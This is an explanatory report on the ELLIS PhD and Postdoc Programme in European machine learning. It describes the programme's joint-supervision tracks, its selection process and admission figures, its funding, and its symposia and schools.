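# The ELLIS PhD and Postdoc Programme: joint supervision, selection and training

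## What the programme is and how joint supervision works

The ELLIS PhD and Postdoc Programme is a European scheme for training researchers in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which systems learn from data. Each student or postdoc has two supervisors, usually in different countries, and sometimes one of them works at a company. ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, has run the programme since 2020. Despite its name, ELLIS is a non-profit network of scientists who keep their posts at universities, research institutes and companies. In late 2026 it had 52 sites in 21 countries and more than 2,300 members, according to ELLIS's *Resources for Journalists*.

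European machine learning researchers founded ELLIS in Montreal on 6 December 2018, and the University of Edinburgh's report of the launch (2018) lists a pan-European PhD programme among the plans. According to ELLIS's general FAQ, the founders worried that many of the best places to do a doctorate were in North America and drew talented Europeans away. They also worried that basic research was moving into industrial labs that paid better, and that companies from outside Europe owned most of the leading ones.

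The doctoral programme is mainly a way to compete with North America for young AI researchers. ELLIS (2024) says its purpose is to attract and retain them in Europe. The reasoning is that a single European university struggles to compete with the top schools abroad, while candidates on other continents can more easily find many labs recruiting under one name. Joint supervision is also meant to connect those labs. Andreas Geiger, who chaired the programme's committee when the first students joined, expected it to strengthen the networks behind Europe's competitiveness in the field (ELLIS, 2021). The founders seem to have wanted a longer exchange at first. In September 2020, Cyber Valley (2020), an AI research cluster around Stuttgart and Tübingen, announced a one-year stay with the second supervisor. When ELLIS (2020) opened its first call that November, the minimum was six months, and it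 has not changed since.

### Who may supervise, and who employs the student

A researcher's grade within ELLIS determines whether they may supervise. A Fellow is a leading scientist with more than ten years of research experience. A Scholar is an outstanding scientist at an earlier stage, often an assistant professor. The directors of ELLIS's sites and research programmes nominate Fellows and Scholars. A Member must hold a doctorate, publish regularly at the main machine learning venues and be endorsed by two existing Members, according to ELLIS's *Become a Member*.

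Two ordinary Members cannot supervise a student together. At least one of the pair must be a Fellow, a Scholar or part of the Unit Faculty. A Unit is a local ELLIS site at one or more institutions. A Member belongs to its Unit Faculty if the home institution lets them supervise doctorates and the Unit's director has appointed them to recruit for the programme, as ELLIS's *Information for Applicants* (2025) explains. (The 2026 call uses the name "Unit Members".)

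In its FAQ, ELLIS calls the programme a "meta program", meaning a layer on top of existing doctoral programmes. It employs no students and awards no degrees. The primary advisor, who normally works at an academic institution, hires the student through that institution. The student enrols there, or at a university linked to it, and must follow the local rules on admission, pay and graduation. ELLIS matches students to advisors and adds a second supervisor, a calendar of events and, at the end, a certificate and ELLIS membership.

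The advisors must also provide at least three years of funding for a doctoral student and two for a postdoc, and they agree between themselves who pays for which period. ELLIS cannot tell applicants in advance what the pay will be, because it varies by country and advisor, and some institutions offer an employment contract while others offer a stipend. Some doctorates last longer than three years. The Cambridge–Tübingen fellowships, whose applicants go through ELLIS first, last four years, with roughly three spent in one city and one in the other, and the University of Cambridge awards the degree. Applicants interviewing for a longer doctorate may want to ask who pays in the fourth year.

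### The three tracks

A student joins one of three tracks, depending on where the second supervisor works and in what field. The table follows ELLIS's 2026 call for applications, since some older pages differ. For example, ELLIS's *PhD & Postdoc Program Details* omits ordinary Members from the list of people who may supervise from a company, but the 2026 call includes them.

| Track | Who may supervise | Where the partners must be | How the student divides the time |
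|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | A Fellow, Scholar or Unit Faculty, plus a second researcher of any ELLIS grade | Two academic institutions in different European countries | At least 6 months with the co-advisor, in one visit or several |
| Industry | The same grades, with one advisor at a university and one at an industrial partner | Both in Europe; the same country or city will do | At least half at the university and at least 6 months with the industrial partner, in a block or spread out |
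| Interdisciplinary | A Fellow or Scholar, plus a tenured academic in a field outside AI | Both in Europe; the same city or university will do | At least half with the primary advisor and at least 6 months with the co-advisor; no fixed stay if both work at one university |

Only the academic track requires supervision in two countries. ELLIS's *PhD & Postdoc Program* page describes this as a feature of the whole programme, and the 2026 call opens similarly, but the call's detailed rules relax the requirement for the industry track. An industrial partner can be in the same country as the university, or even the same city. Its lab and the industry advisor must be in Europe, but its headquarters can be anywhere. Under ELLIS's admission form for the industry track, the partner can also be a non-profit organisation or a government body, provided it grants no degrees and academic research is not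 its main business.

The six months need not be consecutive. A student who spends two days a week at a company has over half the working week left for the university, and would need about 65 weeks to accumulate six months of full-time work at the company. If the university and company already run a joint research lab on one site, the student and both advisors can, with ELLIS's approval, agree to meet at least six times a year instead of dividing the student's week. The requirement is lighter for postdocs in the academic and industry tracks, who must spend six weeks a year with the second host under ELLIS's nomination rules.

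By the time of ELLIS's *Annual Report 2025*, 84 per cent of students in the programme had joined the academic track. This track gives them a second research group, with its facilities and contacts, in a country where they might later look for work. It also requires them to move abroad for half a year, which is easy for some and nearly impossible for others.

The industry track removes that obstacle and can offer data and computing power that a university lacks. But ELLIS does not arrange partnerships with companies and considers only collaborations that are already active. In practice, the track is open to students whose advisor already works with a company or who have their own connection to one.

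ELLIS added the interdisciplinary track in 2024 for projects that need an expert from another field, such as a biologist or a lawyer, as much as a machine learning researcher. Its students may publish in the co-advisor's field if the programme's committee approves the venue, whereas the other tracks count only papers at listed machine learning venues. The ELLIS advisor on this track must be a Fellow or Scholar, as Unit Faculty can recruit only for the other two tracks.

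### Two pairings under the rules

Zhijing Jin, who won one of ELLIS's dissertation awards in 2025 for work on causality in language processing, had two academic supervisors: Bernhard Schölkopf at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen and Mrinmaya Sachan at ETH Zurich. Both are Fellows, though the academic track requires only a Fellow and a Member. The supervisors must work in different countries, so the same two Fellows could not have supervised Jin on this track if Sachan had worked in Munich. The student must also spend at least six months with the co-advisor.

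Karsten Roth had one supervisor in academia and one in industry. ELLIS's *Information session for shortlisted applicants* (2023) lists them as Zeynep Akata at the University of Tübingen and Oriol Vinyals at Google DeepMind, the AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Roth spent the exchange at DeepMind in London, according to the Explainable Machine Learning group's page on Roth. This satisfies the location rule because London is in Europe, even though Alphabet is American. In addition to the ELLIS programme, Roth belonged to a Max Planck graduate school and held a fellowship from the chipmaker Qualcomm.

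The pairing crossed a border, but it did not have to. José Pombal began an industry-track doctorate in 2024 under André Martins at Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon and at Unbabel, a translation company founded in the same city. If the supervision at Unbabel is also in Lisbon, Pombal can meet every condition without leaving the city.

Roth defended the thesis in June 2025 and then joined Google DeepMind in Zurich (Akata, 2025). By the programme's stated aim this is a success, since a strong researcher stayed in Europe. It is less of a success if the concern is that foreign-owned labs hire people universities would like to keep. The industry track brings these two founding concerns into conflict, and one career is not enough to judge which matters more.

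### Exceptions: Britain, Canada and the Max Planck network

"Europe" in these rules includes associated countries that have an ELLIS unit, such as Israel. Under ELLIS's *Guidelines for the PhD Admission Process*, the United Kingdom counts as one country, so a student in Edinburgh cannot meet the academic track's requirement with six months in Cambridge. In the academic track, the co-advisor may work outside Europe only if they are an ELLIS Fellow or Scholar.

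In November 2024, ELLIS announced an agreement that made the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) the first partner outside Europe whose researchers could join the pool of advisors (ELLIS, 2024). CIFAR Fellows in Canada or the United States and holders of a Canadian AI Chair may now supervise in any track, as long as the other advisor is a Fellow or Scholar in Europe. This is the only case in which a university outside Europe may award the degree.

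The Max Planck Society, Germany's large organisation for basic research, launched its own doctoral programme in September 2025, the Max Planck Artificial Intelligence Network (MP-AIX), with ELLIS as a partner. It pairs an advisor close to machine learning with one in a field that applies it, normally at two Max Planck institutes, and a researcher from the ELLIS network can be a co-advisor. Unlike ELLIS, MP-AIX pays towards salaries. For at least three years, central funds cover half of the personnel costs and the advisors' institutes cover the other half. Since autumn 2026 the two programmes have shared an application portal, and candidates can choose either or both, according to MP-AIX's *FAQs for Candidates*.

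Getting into both MP-AIX and the ELLIS PhD programme is harder. Under MP-AIX's general FAQ, the main advisor must be a Max Planck director or independent group leader who is also recruiting that year as an ELLIS Fellow, Scholar or Unit Faculty. The 2026 ELLIS call, which places these students in the interdisciplinary track, specifies a Fellow or Scholar and does not mention Unit Faculty. A candidate whose Max Planck advisor is Unit Faculty would be wise to ask ELLIS before counting on a place in both.

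### From an offer to full admission

After a candidate accepts an advisor's offer and the advisor reports this to ELLIS, the candidate holds a conditional place. In the 2025/26 round, advisors had to report acceptances by 1 May. For the place to become final, the university had to admit the student, and the student and primary advisor had to find a co-advisor and submit a Letter of Intent by 15 September. The 2026 call allows a similar period of up to five months after acceptance.

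The student and both advisors sign the letter. It sets out who pays during which period, how the student will divide the time and which institution will grant the degree. The industry track's version also commits the student to at least one first-author paper at a leading venue such as the NeurIPS or ICML conferences. ELLIS withholds the certificate and the membership from anyone who finishes without meeting the conditions.

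Lacking a co-advisor is probably the least harmful problem a student can face. The student cannot complete admission to ELLIS without one, but ELLIS does not provide the job or the university place, and an advisor can nominate the student later, once the student has published. However, the choice of co-advisor can be narrower than it looks, because funding is sometimes tied to a joint project between two particular partners.

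Rejection by the university is worse because it cancels both the ELLIS offer and the doctorate. Some institutions, including Oxford and EPFL in Lausanne, set their own strict deadlines, which can fall in December or earlier, months before ELLIS advisors make offers. A candidate who waits for the ELLIS offer before applying to the university may lose a year, or lose the position if its funding cannot be postponed.

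Funding can also fall through. An advisor may make an offer that depends on winning a grant or a local scholarship. In an example from ELLIS's 2023 session for shortlisted applicants, a professor and a candidate agree in spring, but the local programme doesn't decide until July. ELLIS can admit the candidate conditionally in the meantime, but the admission lapses if the local programme refuses. At MP-AIX, the steering committee also decides which candidates to fund after offers go out. In the schedule for the 2026/27 round, this step runs from early March to mid-April.

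The Letter of Intent offers little protection in any of these cases. It is not legally binding, and any party can withdraw without liability. ELLIS claims no intellectual property, and the letter leaves it to the two hosts without granting anyone a licence. This may rarely matter when both hosts are universities, but when one is a company, it can determine whether the student is free to publish the central result of the thesis. ELLIS expects publication, but its letter does not replace the student's contract with the company. It is best to settle ownership and the right to publish before signing either document.

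### What the programme's own funders pay for

Advisors pay the students, so the programme's own budget goes mostly on other things. Its main funders have been European Union research projects: ELISE (2020 to 2024), ELIAS (2023 to 2027) and ELLIOT (2025 to 2029). ELSA, a network for secure and safe AI, has also contributed. Students benefit directly through travel funding. For example, ELISE supported exchange visits, and ELIAS has paid for travel to the annual symposium.

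That changed for a small group in June 2026, when ELLIS (2026) announced that G-Research, a firm that uses mathematics and machine learning to predict financial markets, had agreed to support 36 students between 2026 and 2028. Twelve receive tuition fees and a contribution to living costs throughout a three-year doctorate. The other 24 receive fees and expenses for the six-month exchange. ELLIS describes the package as including fully funded scholarships, but a contribution to living costs may well leave a gap for the advisor to fill. Only students whose primary advisor works at the ELLIS sites in Paris, Tübingen, Munich or Amsterdam are eligible, so an applicant with a primary advisor in Lisbon or Warsaw still depends on what the advisors can raise.

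## How students and postdocs are selected, and how many there are

Researchers join the ELLIS programme in one of two ways. People looking for a doctoral position apply through the central call, a yearly round in which one application can reach many advisors. PhD students and postdocs who already work with an ELLIS advisor can join at any time of year if that advisor nominates them, and this is the only way for postdocs to join.

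The central call is very competitive. In the 2025/26 round about 4,500 people registered on the portal, 2,111 submitted an application and 121 were accepted, according to ELLIS (2026). The acceptance rate was 2.7 per cent of those who registered and 5.7 per cent of those who submitted. The second figure is the better guide for people who plan to submit an application.

### The application

ELLIS kept its portal open from 1 to 31 October 2026 for doctorates starting in 2027. The 2024 deadline was 15 November (ELLIS, 2024), and a few ELLIS pages still show that date.

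Candidates list research areas and up to ten preferred advisors on the form. They also upload a CV, transcripts from all their university studies with an English translation, and a two-page letter. The letter must explain why they want a doctorate within ELLIS and describe their past and planned research. They may add a thesis, a published paper or a portfolio.

Each candidate needs two or three references. At least two must come from established researchers, such as group leaders or lecturers, so a postdoc can write only the third. Researchers in industrial labs can write references, but PhD students and classmates cannot.

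A good application can also fail most easily on its references. Candidates had to request them through the portal by 31 October, and referees had until 25 November to upload them. Candidates cannot send reminders through the portal after the October deadline. They also cannot correct a referee's details once they have sent the request, and ELLIS does not tell them if the request email bounces. ELLIS drops any application that has fewer than two letters, and under its *Privacy Policy* advisors never see an incomplete file.

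Candidates for MP-AIX use the same portal, but their referees have only until 2 November, according to the Max Planck Artificial Intelligence Network's *How to join as PhD*. Someone applying to both programmes can meet both deadlines by giving referees the earlier date.

### Choosing advisors and applying in parallel

The list of ten advisors is not binding. Candidates can change their minds after the interviews, and any recruiting advisor can open any complete application. But ELLIS told applicants in 2023 that advisors usually look only at candidates who named them, so an advisor left off the list may not notice the application. A candidate who finds eight suitable advisors therefore has little reason to name only three. Candidates do not need to write to advisors beforehand, since advisors cannot see applications until the call has closed.

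Each advisor's profile shows whether the candidate must also apply to the university directly. ELLIS usually announces its shortlist by mid-January, so candidates for universities with earlier deadlines have to apply there before they know whether ELLIS has shortlisted them. ELLIS advises candidates to apply to both if in doubt.

### Central review

Applications are reviewed in November and December. As ELLIS described the process in 2023, three evaluators, usually postdocs whom the advisors appoint from their own labs, first screen each application. Three recruiting advisors then check that the candidate meets ELLIS's standard. An algorithm assigns the reviewers by research area and, where possible, by the candidate's preferred advisors. ELLIS bases the shortlist on median scores, so one very harsh or generous reviewer should have little effect.

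The criteria in ELLIS's 2025 *Information for Applicants* are:

- academic performance so far, and potential
- track record, allowing for career stage, opportunities and differences between fields
- competence in the chosen research area
- the quality and originality of the letter and research statement
- contribution to an interdisciplinary and diverse community
- fit with the programme and with ELLIS's vision

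A paper at a leading venue helps, but candidates do not need one. They also do not need a computer science degree, as many ELLIS students studied physics, mathematics or engineering. Some universities accept candidates with only a bachelor's degree and others do not, so these candidates may want to check the advisor's profile.

ELLIS expects every advisor who joins the call, and the postdocs they appoint, to assess a batch of applications. If each application still has three first readers, the 415 evaluators in 2025/26 had to write more than 6,300 reviews, or about 15 each, before the senior researchers began theirs.

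ELLIS and MP-AIX share this evaluation but decide separately, according to MP-AIX.

### Interviews and offers

ELLIS once used ranked lists from candidates and advisors to match them for interviews or offers. By 2022, it had replaced this matching with a central shortlist and left the rest of the selection to advisors. They now choose whom to interview and typically see three to five people per position between January and mid-February. Some ask for a presentation or set a coding exercise, and others just have a conversation. Advisors can keep interviewing after February if the position is still open.

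Offers follow from late February, and advisors report acceptances to ELLIS by 1 May. Candidates with several interviews need time to compare offers.

In 2023 ELLIS quoted a code of conduct that barred advisors from pressuring students to accept an offer before 1 March. Interviews ended on 15 February, so students had at least two weeks to decide.

It is unclear whether the 1 March date still applies. The ELLIS guidelines for 2025/26 kept the February date for the end of interviews but did not repeat the 1 March rule. The Max Planck network's page on the joint 2026 call refers to a code that bars pressure to accept prematurely, but gives no date. If an advisor presses a student for an answer in February, the student still has good grounds to object, but can check the date with the ELLIS office before relying on it.

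### An example: the 2021/22 round

ELLIS has published the most detail about its second round, which recruited students to start in autumn 2022. The headcounts below for the middle three stages are calculated from percentages ELLIS published.

| Stage | Candidates | Share of those registered |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | over 1,700 | 100% |
| Shortlisted | about 340 | 20% |
| Interviewed | about 218 | 13% |
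| Received an offer | about 99 | 6% |
| Joined | just over 50 | 3% |

Reaching the shortlist raised a candidate's chance of an offer from about 6 per cent to 29 per cent. More than a third of the shortlist, about 120 people, got no interviews, although all of them had excellent scores. At this stage, an offer depends on whether an advisor with money for a post wants that particular person. A high score doesn't guarantee that, so shortlisted candidates have good reason to keep their other applications open.

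Only about half of the people with an offer joined. Some may have preferred another university, while others may have lost the funding or failed to gain admission locally. ELLIS gives no breakdown, though the number who went to North America instead would directly test the programme's purpose. At least one student, Siddhartha Gairola, then at Microsoft Research India, turned down two offers from top-five American schools for the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, citing a better research fit and good conversations with the advisor's group (ELLIS, 2022).

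Most advisors who join the call do not become the primary advisor of a new student. In 2021/22, 39 of 125 did, and the following year nearly 60 of 172 did, according to ELLIS's *New talent on board* (2023). Some researchers sign up only to find students they can co-advise, so not all of the others failed to fill a post. A professor who joins can expect to review many applications, with perhaps a one-in-three chance of recruiting through the call.

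### Nomination

An advisor who is a Fellow, Scholar or Unit Faculty member can nominate a PhD student or postdoc they already work with. Only the advisor can submit the form, and ELLIS normally decides within a month.

PhD students need at least one first-author paper at a leading machine learning venue. The ELLIS Board keeps the list of venues, which includes general conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML and specialist ones in vision, language and robotics. Students on the interdisciplinary track can use a paper from another field if they justify the choice of venue. Postdocs do not need a paper, but they have to become ELLIS members first.

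ELLIS prefers to admit PhD students in their first two years, though it sometimes accepts them in their last. As an exception for nominated students on the industry track, a company researcher outside ELLIS can be the second advisor if they have published a paper with the student at a leading venue.

The two routes suit people at different stages. The central call takes about five months from the opening of the portal to the first offers, and ELLIS judges applicants mostly on promise. Nomination is much quicker, but the candidate must already have a position and, for PhD students, a result that other researchers have accepted. Nomination also gives people rejected in the central call a second chance, because they can find a post with an ELLIS Fellow by another route, publish, and join later.

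The routes overlap slightly. A student who is in the first six months of a doctorate with an ELLIS advisor and does not have the required paper may enter through the central call if the advisor is recruiting that year (a condition given in the ELLIS FAQ). Some people admitted centrally therefore already have their post. MP-AIX, by contrast, pays only for new positions.

### Six rounds in figures

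A dash marks a figure that ELLIS's announcements of the round do not include.

| Round | Registered | Submitted | Advisors | Admitted | Admitted as share of registered | Women among those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020/21 | over 1,300 | – | – | about 60 | 4.6% | – |
| 2021/22 | over 1,700 | – | 125 | just over 50 | 3% | 13% |
| 2022/23 | about 1,900 | – | 172 | 76 | 4% | about a third |
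| 2023/24 | over 3,160 | – | – | 120 | 3.8% | over 20% |
| 2024/25 | about 3,200 | about 1,480 (implied) | about 150 (forecast) | 90 | 2.8% | 29% (possibly all students) |
| 2025/26 | about 4,500 | 2,111 | 231 | 121 | 2.7% | 26% |

Just over 1,300 people registered for the first ELLIS call. Over the next five years, registrations more than tripled, while admissions only doubled. Admissions depend on how many advisors have a funded post to fill, which does not rise with the number of applicants. In 2024/25, for example, registrations held steady while admissions fell from 120 to 90. ELLIS (2025) called it "another strong year" and did not explain the drop. Fewer advisors may have taken part, but the figure of 150 advisors is a forecast ELLIS made before the round.

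The falling acceptance rate exaggerates how much harder it has become to get in, because more than half of those who registered in 2025/26 never submitted an application. ELLIS reported a 43 per cent rise in submissions that year, which implies about 1,480 the year before and an acceptance rate of 6.1 per cent, compared with 5.7 per cent in 2025/26. The change for ELLIS candidates may be even smaller, because the totals may include people who used the ELLIS portal to apply only to MP-AIX, an option introduced in autumn 2025 (ELLIS, 2025).

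The figure of "more than 3,100" interested candidates in ELLIS's admission guidelines for the 2025/26 round differs from the table. It looks like a leftover from 2023/24, because ELLIS also reported a 41 per cent rise on the previous year's 3,200, which gives about 4,500.

Applicant figures for the call that closed on 31 October 2026 do not appear to be public yet. Beforehand, ELLIS expected about 200 advisors to take part. It also repeated its usual estimate that it accepts under 5 per cent of registered applicants and 5 to 10 per cent of eligible ones.

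### Women and nationalities

Women's share of the intake has varied a lot, partly because the cohorts are small. The 13 per cent in 2021/22 was six or seven people. In 2022/23 women made up a quarter of those who registered, according to ELLIS, and about a third of those admitted. In 2023/24 they submitted about a quarter of completed applications and took just over a fifth of the places. Most of the imbalance already exists among applicants. These two rounds are poor evidence that selection favours either sex, because women's share rose during selection in the first and fell in the second.

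The figure for 2024/25 is ambiguous because ELLIS applied it to all its PhD students and to only the new ones in the same sentence.

Admission rates differ more clearly by nationality. About 25 per cent of applicants in 2025/26 were European, 19 per cent Indian, 11 per cent Chinese, 11 per cent Iranian and 6 per cent Pakistani. Of the 121 applicants admitted, 51 per cent were European, 13 per cent Chinese and 11 per cent Indian. If the applicant shares refer to submitted applications, about 12 per cent of European applicants were admitted, compared with 7 per cent of Chinese and 3 per cent of Indian applicants.

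That gap could arise without reviewers preferring Europeans. Advisors may already know European candidates through a master's thesis or a colleague, and applicants from farther away may be a weaker match for the posts on offer or more likely to go elsewhere. About 69 per cent of the new students already lived in Europe. ELLIS set out both to attract talent and to retain it, and on these numbers the central call does more to retain talent than to attract it.

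### The size of the programme

ELLIS reported 422 PhD students in July 2024, including that year's intake. It reported about 400 in June 2025, despite having just admitted 90 more, and about 500 in June 2026.

The dip is probably due to graduations, since the programme's first hundred or so students began by autumn 2021 and would have been finishing around 2025. The latest total must leave out some former students, because the six central rounds alone admitted about 517 people, not counting anyone who joined by nomination. ELLIS does not say whom each total includes, so the totals are not a sound basis for calculating growth or drop-out rates.

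In June 2026, 83 per cent of students were on the academic track, 13 per cent on the industry track and 4 per cent on the interdisciplinary track. The 2025 figures were 73, 16 and 1 per cent, which add up to only 90, so the 73 is probably a misprint for 83. The industry track's share has fallen from 18 per cent in 2023, when ELLIS counted 294 PhD students and postdocs, but the number of people on it has probably risen from about 53 to about 65 because the programme has grown.

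### What the ELISE total measures

ELISE, the EU project that supported the programme until August 2024, reported recruiting 434 PhD students and postdocs from over 8,000 applicants, more than double its target of 200. The figures appear in *European Learning and Intelligent Systems Excellence*, a report in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research results.

The figures 434 and 8,000 count different groups. The 8,000 matches the number of people who registered for the first four central calls, but those calls admitted only about 306 of them, or 3.8 per cent. The other 128 or so students must have entered mainly by nomination or been among the 40 whom individual institutions had recruited before the first cohort began. Dividing 434 by 8,000 gives 5.4 per cent, which overstates the central calls' acceptance rate because it includes these students.

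"Recruited" also overstates the programme's role for nominees, because it did not hire them; they already had a post in an ELLIS advisor's lab. Joint supervision may have improved their training and perhaps persuaded some to stay in Europe. Even in the central call, advisors pay for the positions and could have advertised many of them without ELLIS.

ELISE beat its target, even counting only the central admissions. The 434 figure is the number of young researchers who had entered the programme. Surely far fewer of them would otherwise have left Europe or never come to it.

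## Training, exchanges and the Doctoral Symposium

Students do most of their work in the primary advisor's lab. ELLIS adds a stay with the co-advisor and a calendar of events, the main one being a yearly symposium for doctoral students.

### The exchange in practice

Wafaa Mohammed, a PhD student at the University of Amsterdam, has used most of what the programme offers. In a testimonial for ELLIS, Mohammed mentions a winter school in Amsterdam, a six-month exchange in Lisbon and a presentation at the 2025 symposium in Warsaw. The exchange took by far the most time, equal to a sixth of a three-year doctorate, while the symposium lasted five days.

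The rules also allow several shorter visits, which may suit students who teach or have a family at home, though each visit adds travel costs. One long stay requires only one move and gives students enough time to start a project with the second group.

The Letter of Intent specifies who pays the salary, but a stay abroad can bring costs the salary does not cover, such as a second rent. ELISE's support for exchange visits has ended, and the G-Research money will reach only a few students. Other students would benefit from asking both advisors about rent and travel before signing the letter.

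Separate grants cover travel to the symposium, and their rules change from year to year. For Lisbon in 2026, two projects offered to cover travel and accommodation, according to ELLIS. ELIAS, one of the EU projects behind the programme, paid for ELLIS PhD students and postdocs with a confirmed place, first come, first served, until the money ran out. ELIZA, a German graduate school in AI, paid for ELLIS PhD students in Berlin, Darmstadt, Freiburg, Heidelberg, Munich, Saarbrücken and Tübingen. ELLIS invited every participant to apply, but under these conditions students outside the programme could get neither grant.

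A year earlier, for Warsaw, ELIAS had paid only for people at organisations that belonged to the project. But the ELSA network accepted applications from anyone doing research at an institution in the EU or an associated country, so a student at Amsterdam, like Mohammed, could apply to ELSA whether or not the university belonged to either project.

### The Doctoral Symposium and its hosts

The ELLIS Doctoral Symposium (EDS) lets students from dozens of institutions meet in person. They present their research on posters and in short talks, hear keynotes from senior researchers and look for people to work with. PhD students organise it together with the host site and the programme's coordinators.

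ELLIS sites bid to host the symposium almost two years ahead. According to ELLIS's *Call for proposals* (2025), a bid is at most two pages and sets out the dates, topics, venue, capacity and budget. The call also covers the summer and winter schools. ELLIS selects bids for excellence and for diversity of topic and geography, and it favours new themes and sites that have not yet hosted a school.

The programme has no budget for these events, so hosts rely on their own resources, sponsors and fees. This gives them considerable influence over the content. ELLIS published the titles of 12 talks at the Lisbon symposium, and seven of the speakers worked at the University of Lisbon or its engineering school, Instituto Superior Técnico.

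Four of the six editions so far had a theme. Tübingen and Helsinki appear to have covered machine learning in general.

| Year | Place | Theme | Reported attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Tübingen | – | 100 PhD students accepted |
| 2022 | Alicante | AI for good | about 150 students and researchers |
| 2023 | Helsinki | – | 120 PhD students |
| 2024 | Paris | AI and sustainability | more than 100 PhD students |
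| 2025 | Warsaw | Robust AI | nearly 180 people, including speakers and sponsors |
| 2026 | Lisbon | Trustworthy AI | more than 100 people, including researchers and industry experts |

The attendance figures do not show a trend, because some include only students and others include everyone. The Paris figure comes from ELLIS's *Over 100 PhD students from across Europe gather in Paris* (2024) and the Warsaw figure from ELLIS's *Bright Minds, Robust Ideas* (2025).

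ELLIS does not seem to have announced the 2027 host. Bids closed on 1 November 2025, and bids for 2028 closed a year later, so it has presumably chosen one. Earlier hosts became public sooner. IDEAS NCBR's *Get ready for EDS 2025* (2024) named Warsaw as the next host and gave the theme as the Paris edition was ending, and the Warsaw organisers planned to reveal the next location at their closing ceremony. Students planning for 2027 can ask the programme's coordinators.

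### Lisbon, 27 to 30 July 2026

The Lisbon symposium had room for 200 people. Registration opened first to ELLIS PhD students and postdocs, and to other PhD students whose supervisors belong to ELLIS. Students from outside the network could apply only in a second round, if places remained. According to ELLIS, the organisers also gave priority to people early in their doctorates.

The fee for the Lisbon symposium was 150 euros, up from 100 in Warsaw, although the event was a day shorter. The fee covered the sessions, lunches, coffee breaks and social events. Six student volunteers attended free in return for about 15 hours of work.

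Students who needed a visa had good reason to register in the first round. ELLIS issued invitation letters only after payment. Second-round applicants learned on 5 June whether they had a place, which left them just over seven weeks to pay, get the letter and obtain the visa. Applying early also helped with the ELIAS grant.

The organisers probably turned few people away, as attendance was "more than 100", well below the limit unless the true figure was much higher. If it was close to 100, at most a fifth of the programme's roughly 500 students attended. An ELLIS summer school on automated machine learning in Dortmund ran from 27 to 31 July, so nobody could attend all of both events.

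The four-day programme included keynotes of about an hour, shorter talks by early-career researchers, panels and poster sessions. Matthias Bethge of the University of Tübingen led a workshop on turning science into companies. On 29 July, 18 companies and other organisations took part in an industry fair, according to INESC-ID (2026), a Lisbon research institute that helped to host the event. Participants included Sword Health, a health technology company, and Feedzai, a financial technology company that also provided a speaker. Several students also came to INESC-ID's stand to ask about postdoc posts.

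### How much of the programme concerned safety

The 12 talk titles in ELLIS's *Bringing the AI Research Community Together in Lisbon* suggest that the "Trustworthy AI" meeting was closer to an ordinary machine learning conference than to one mostly about preventing harm from AI. The table sorts the talks by title.

| Relation to safety | Talks |
|---|---|
| Directly about preventing harm from AI | Asja Fischer on detecting and watermarking AI-generated content |
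| About explaining models, protecting privacy or coping with difficult data | Desmond Elliott on explaining models that combine images and text; João Santinha on privacy and explanation in medical imaging; Catarina Barata on health records with missing data; Zita Marinho on models that adapt while in use |
| Other machine learning | André Martins on multilingual language models; Marcos Treviso on a more efficient model design; Gustau Camps-Valls on climate extremes; Miguel Couceiro on reconciling knowledge; Ana Paiva on social intelligence; Jacopo Bono on financial data; Emanuel Gonçalves on finding drug targets |

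Only Fischer's talk was plainly about safety. A generous count that includes the whole second row gives five of the 12. No title mentions alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

The count could be slightly too low. ELLIS's advance programme included a talk by Isabel Valera, who works on robust machine learning at Saarland University, on trustworthy foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks). ELLIS later listed that subject among the topics covered but left Valera out of its list of speakers. Talk titles are also a rough guide to what a speaker said, and they don't cover the posters, where students show their own work.

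The Warsaw symposium's label, "Robust AI", was similarly loose. Two of the eight keynotes on the ELLIS agenda had "robust" in their titles, Dario Floreano's on drones modelled on animals and Alexandra Birch's on multilingual language processing. The keynote closest to alignment was probably the one by Pau Rodríguez López of Apple, on controlling generative models from within. Others dealt with discovering molecules and with narratives on social media. The organisers gave a whole day to robotics and accepted posters on any subject. A funder who wants to train safety researchers should therefore not count attendance at either symposium as safety training.

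### Schools, career events and alumni

Each summer or winter school covers one subject in more depth, usually over three to five days. ELLIS's *Travel and study in Europe* (2026) listed nine for the year. Their subjects included climate extremes (Athens), foundation models (Amsterdam), healthcare and biology (Manchester), autonomous driving (Barcelona) and drug discovery (Saarbrücken). The Saarbrücken school was the only one with "trustworthy" in its title.

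The schools can be much larger than the symposium, and they also admit non-ELLIS students. The Machine Learning Summer School in Tübingen, which ELLIS endorses but did not include in that list, drew more than 250 students over 12 days in August and September 2026. Munich's school in September had 111 participants, including master's students.

The next winter school takes place in Brunico, in northern Italy, from 25 to 29 January 2027. It covers multimodal learning, in which a model handles several kinds of data, such as images and text. ELIAS plans lectures, tutorials and demonstrations, and has set aside about 30 per cent of the scientific programme for students' posters and discussion. Students may get more detailed feedback there than at a large conference's poster session.

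The ELLIS Career Compass, a workshop for people near the end of a doctorate, took place in Tübingen on 5 and 6 October 2026. Mohammed and Harini Sudha of the University of Tübingen led the six students who organised it. About 30 PhD students and postdocs came, although there was room for 50. They heard from a professor, a science manager, a start-up founder, and researchers at Amazon Web Services and Bosch, and they practised writing research proposals and analysing a business case. The workshop may help some of them find a job in Europe, but two days of career advice cannot support ELLIS's claim that the event "demonstrated that Europe's brightest AI researchers have a future here".

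ELLIS held its first alumni meeting in Tübingen on 30 August 2026, jointly with the Center for Learning Systems, a doctoral programme run by the Max Planck Society and ETH Zurich. About 40 people attended, not all of them ELLIS alumni.

Graduates receive a certificate and ELLIS membership. The membership is probably more useful, since it keeps them in the network and can lead to supervising students of their own once they hold a suitable post. In *ELLIS PhD Alumni Event*, their invitation to the alumni meeting, d'Alché-Buc, Delage and colleagues also promised a souvenir and a chance to sign the membership book.

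### Evidence that the training works

Most of the public evidence comes from testimonials. Mohammed credits the programme with speeding up the research and making new collaborations possible. According to ELLIS, Luigi Gresele, a graduate now at the University of Copenhagen, told the alumni meeting that working in another country helps researchers stay open-minded. Both accounts are plausible, but ELLIS chose whom to quote, and students whose exchange went badly are less likely to appear on its website.

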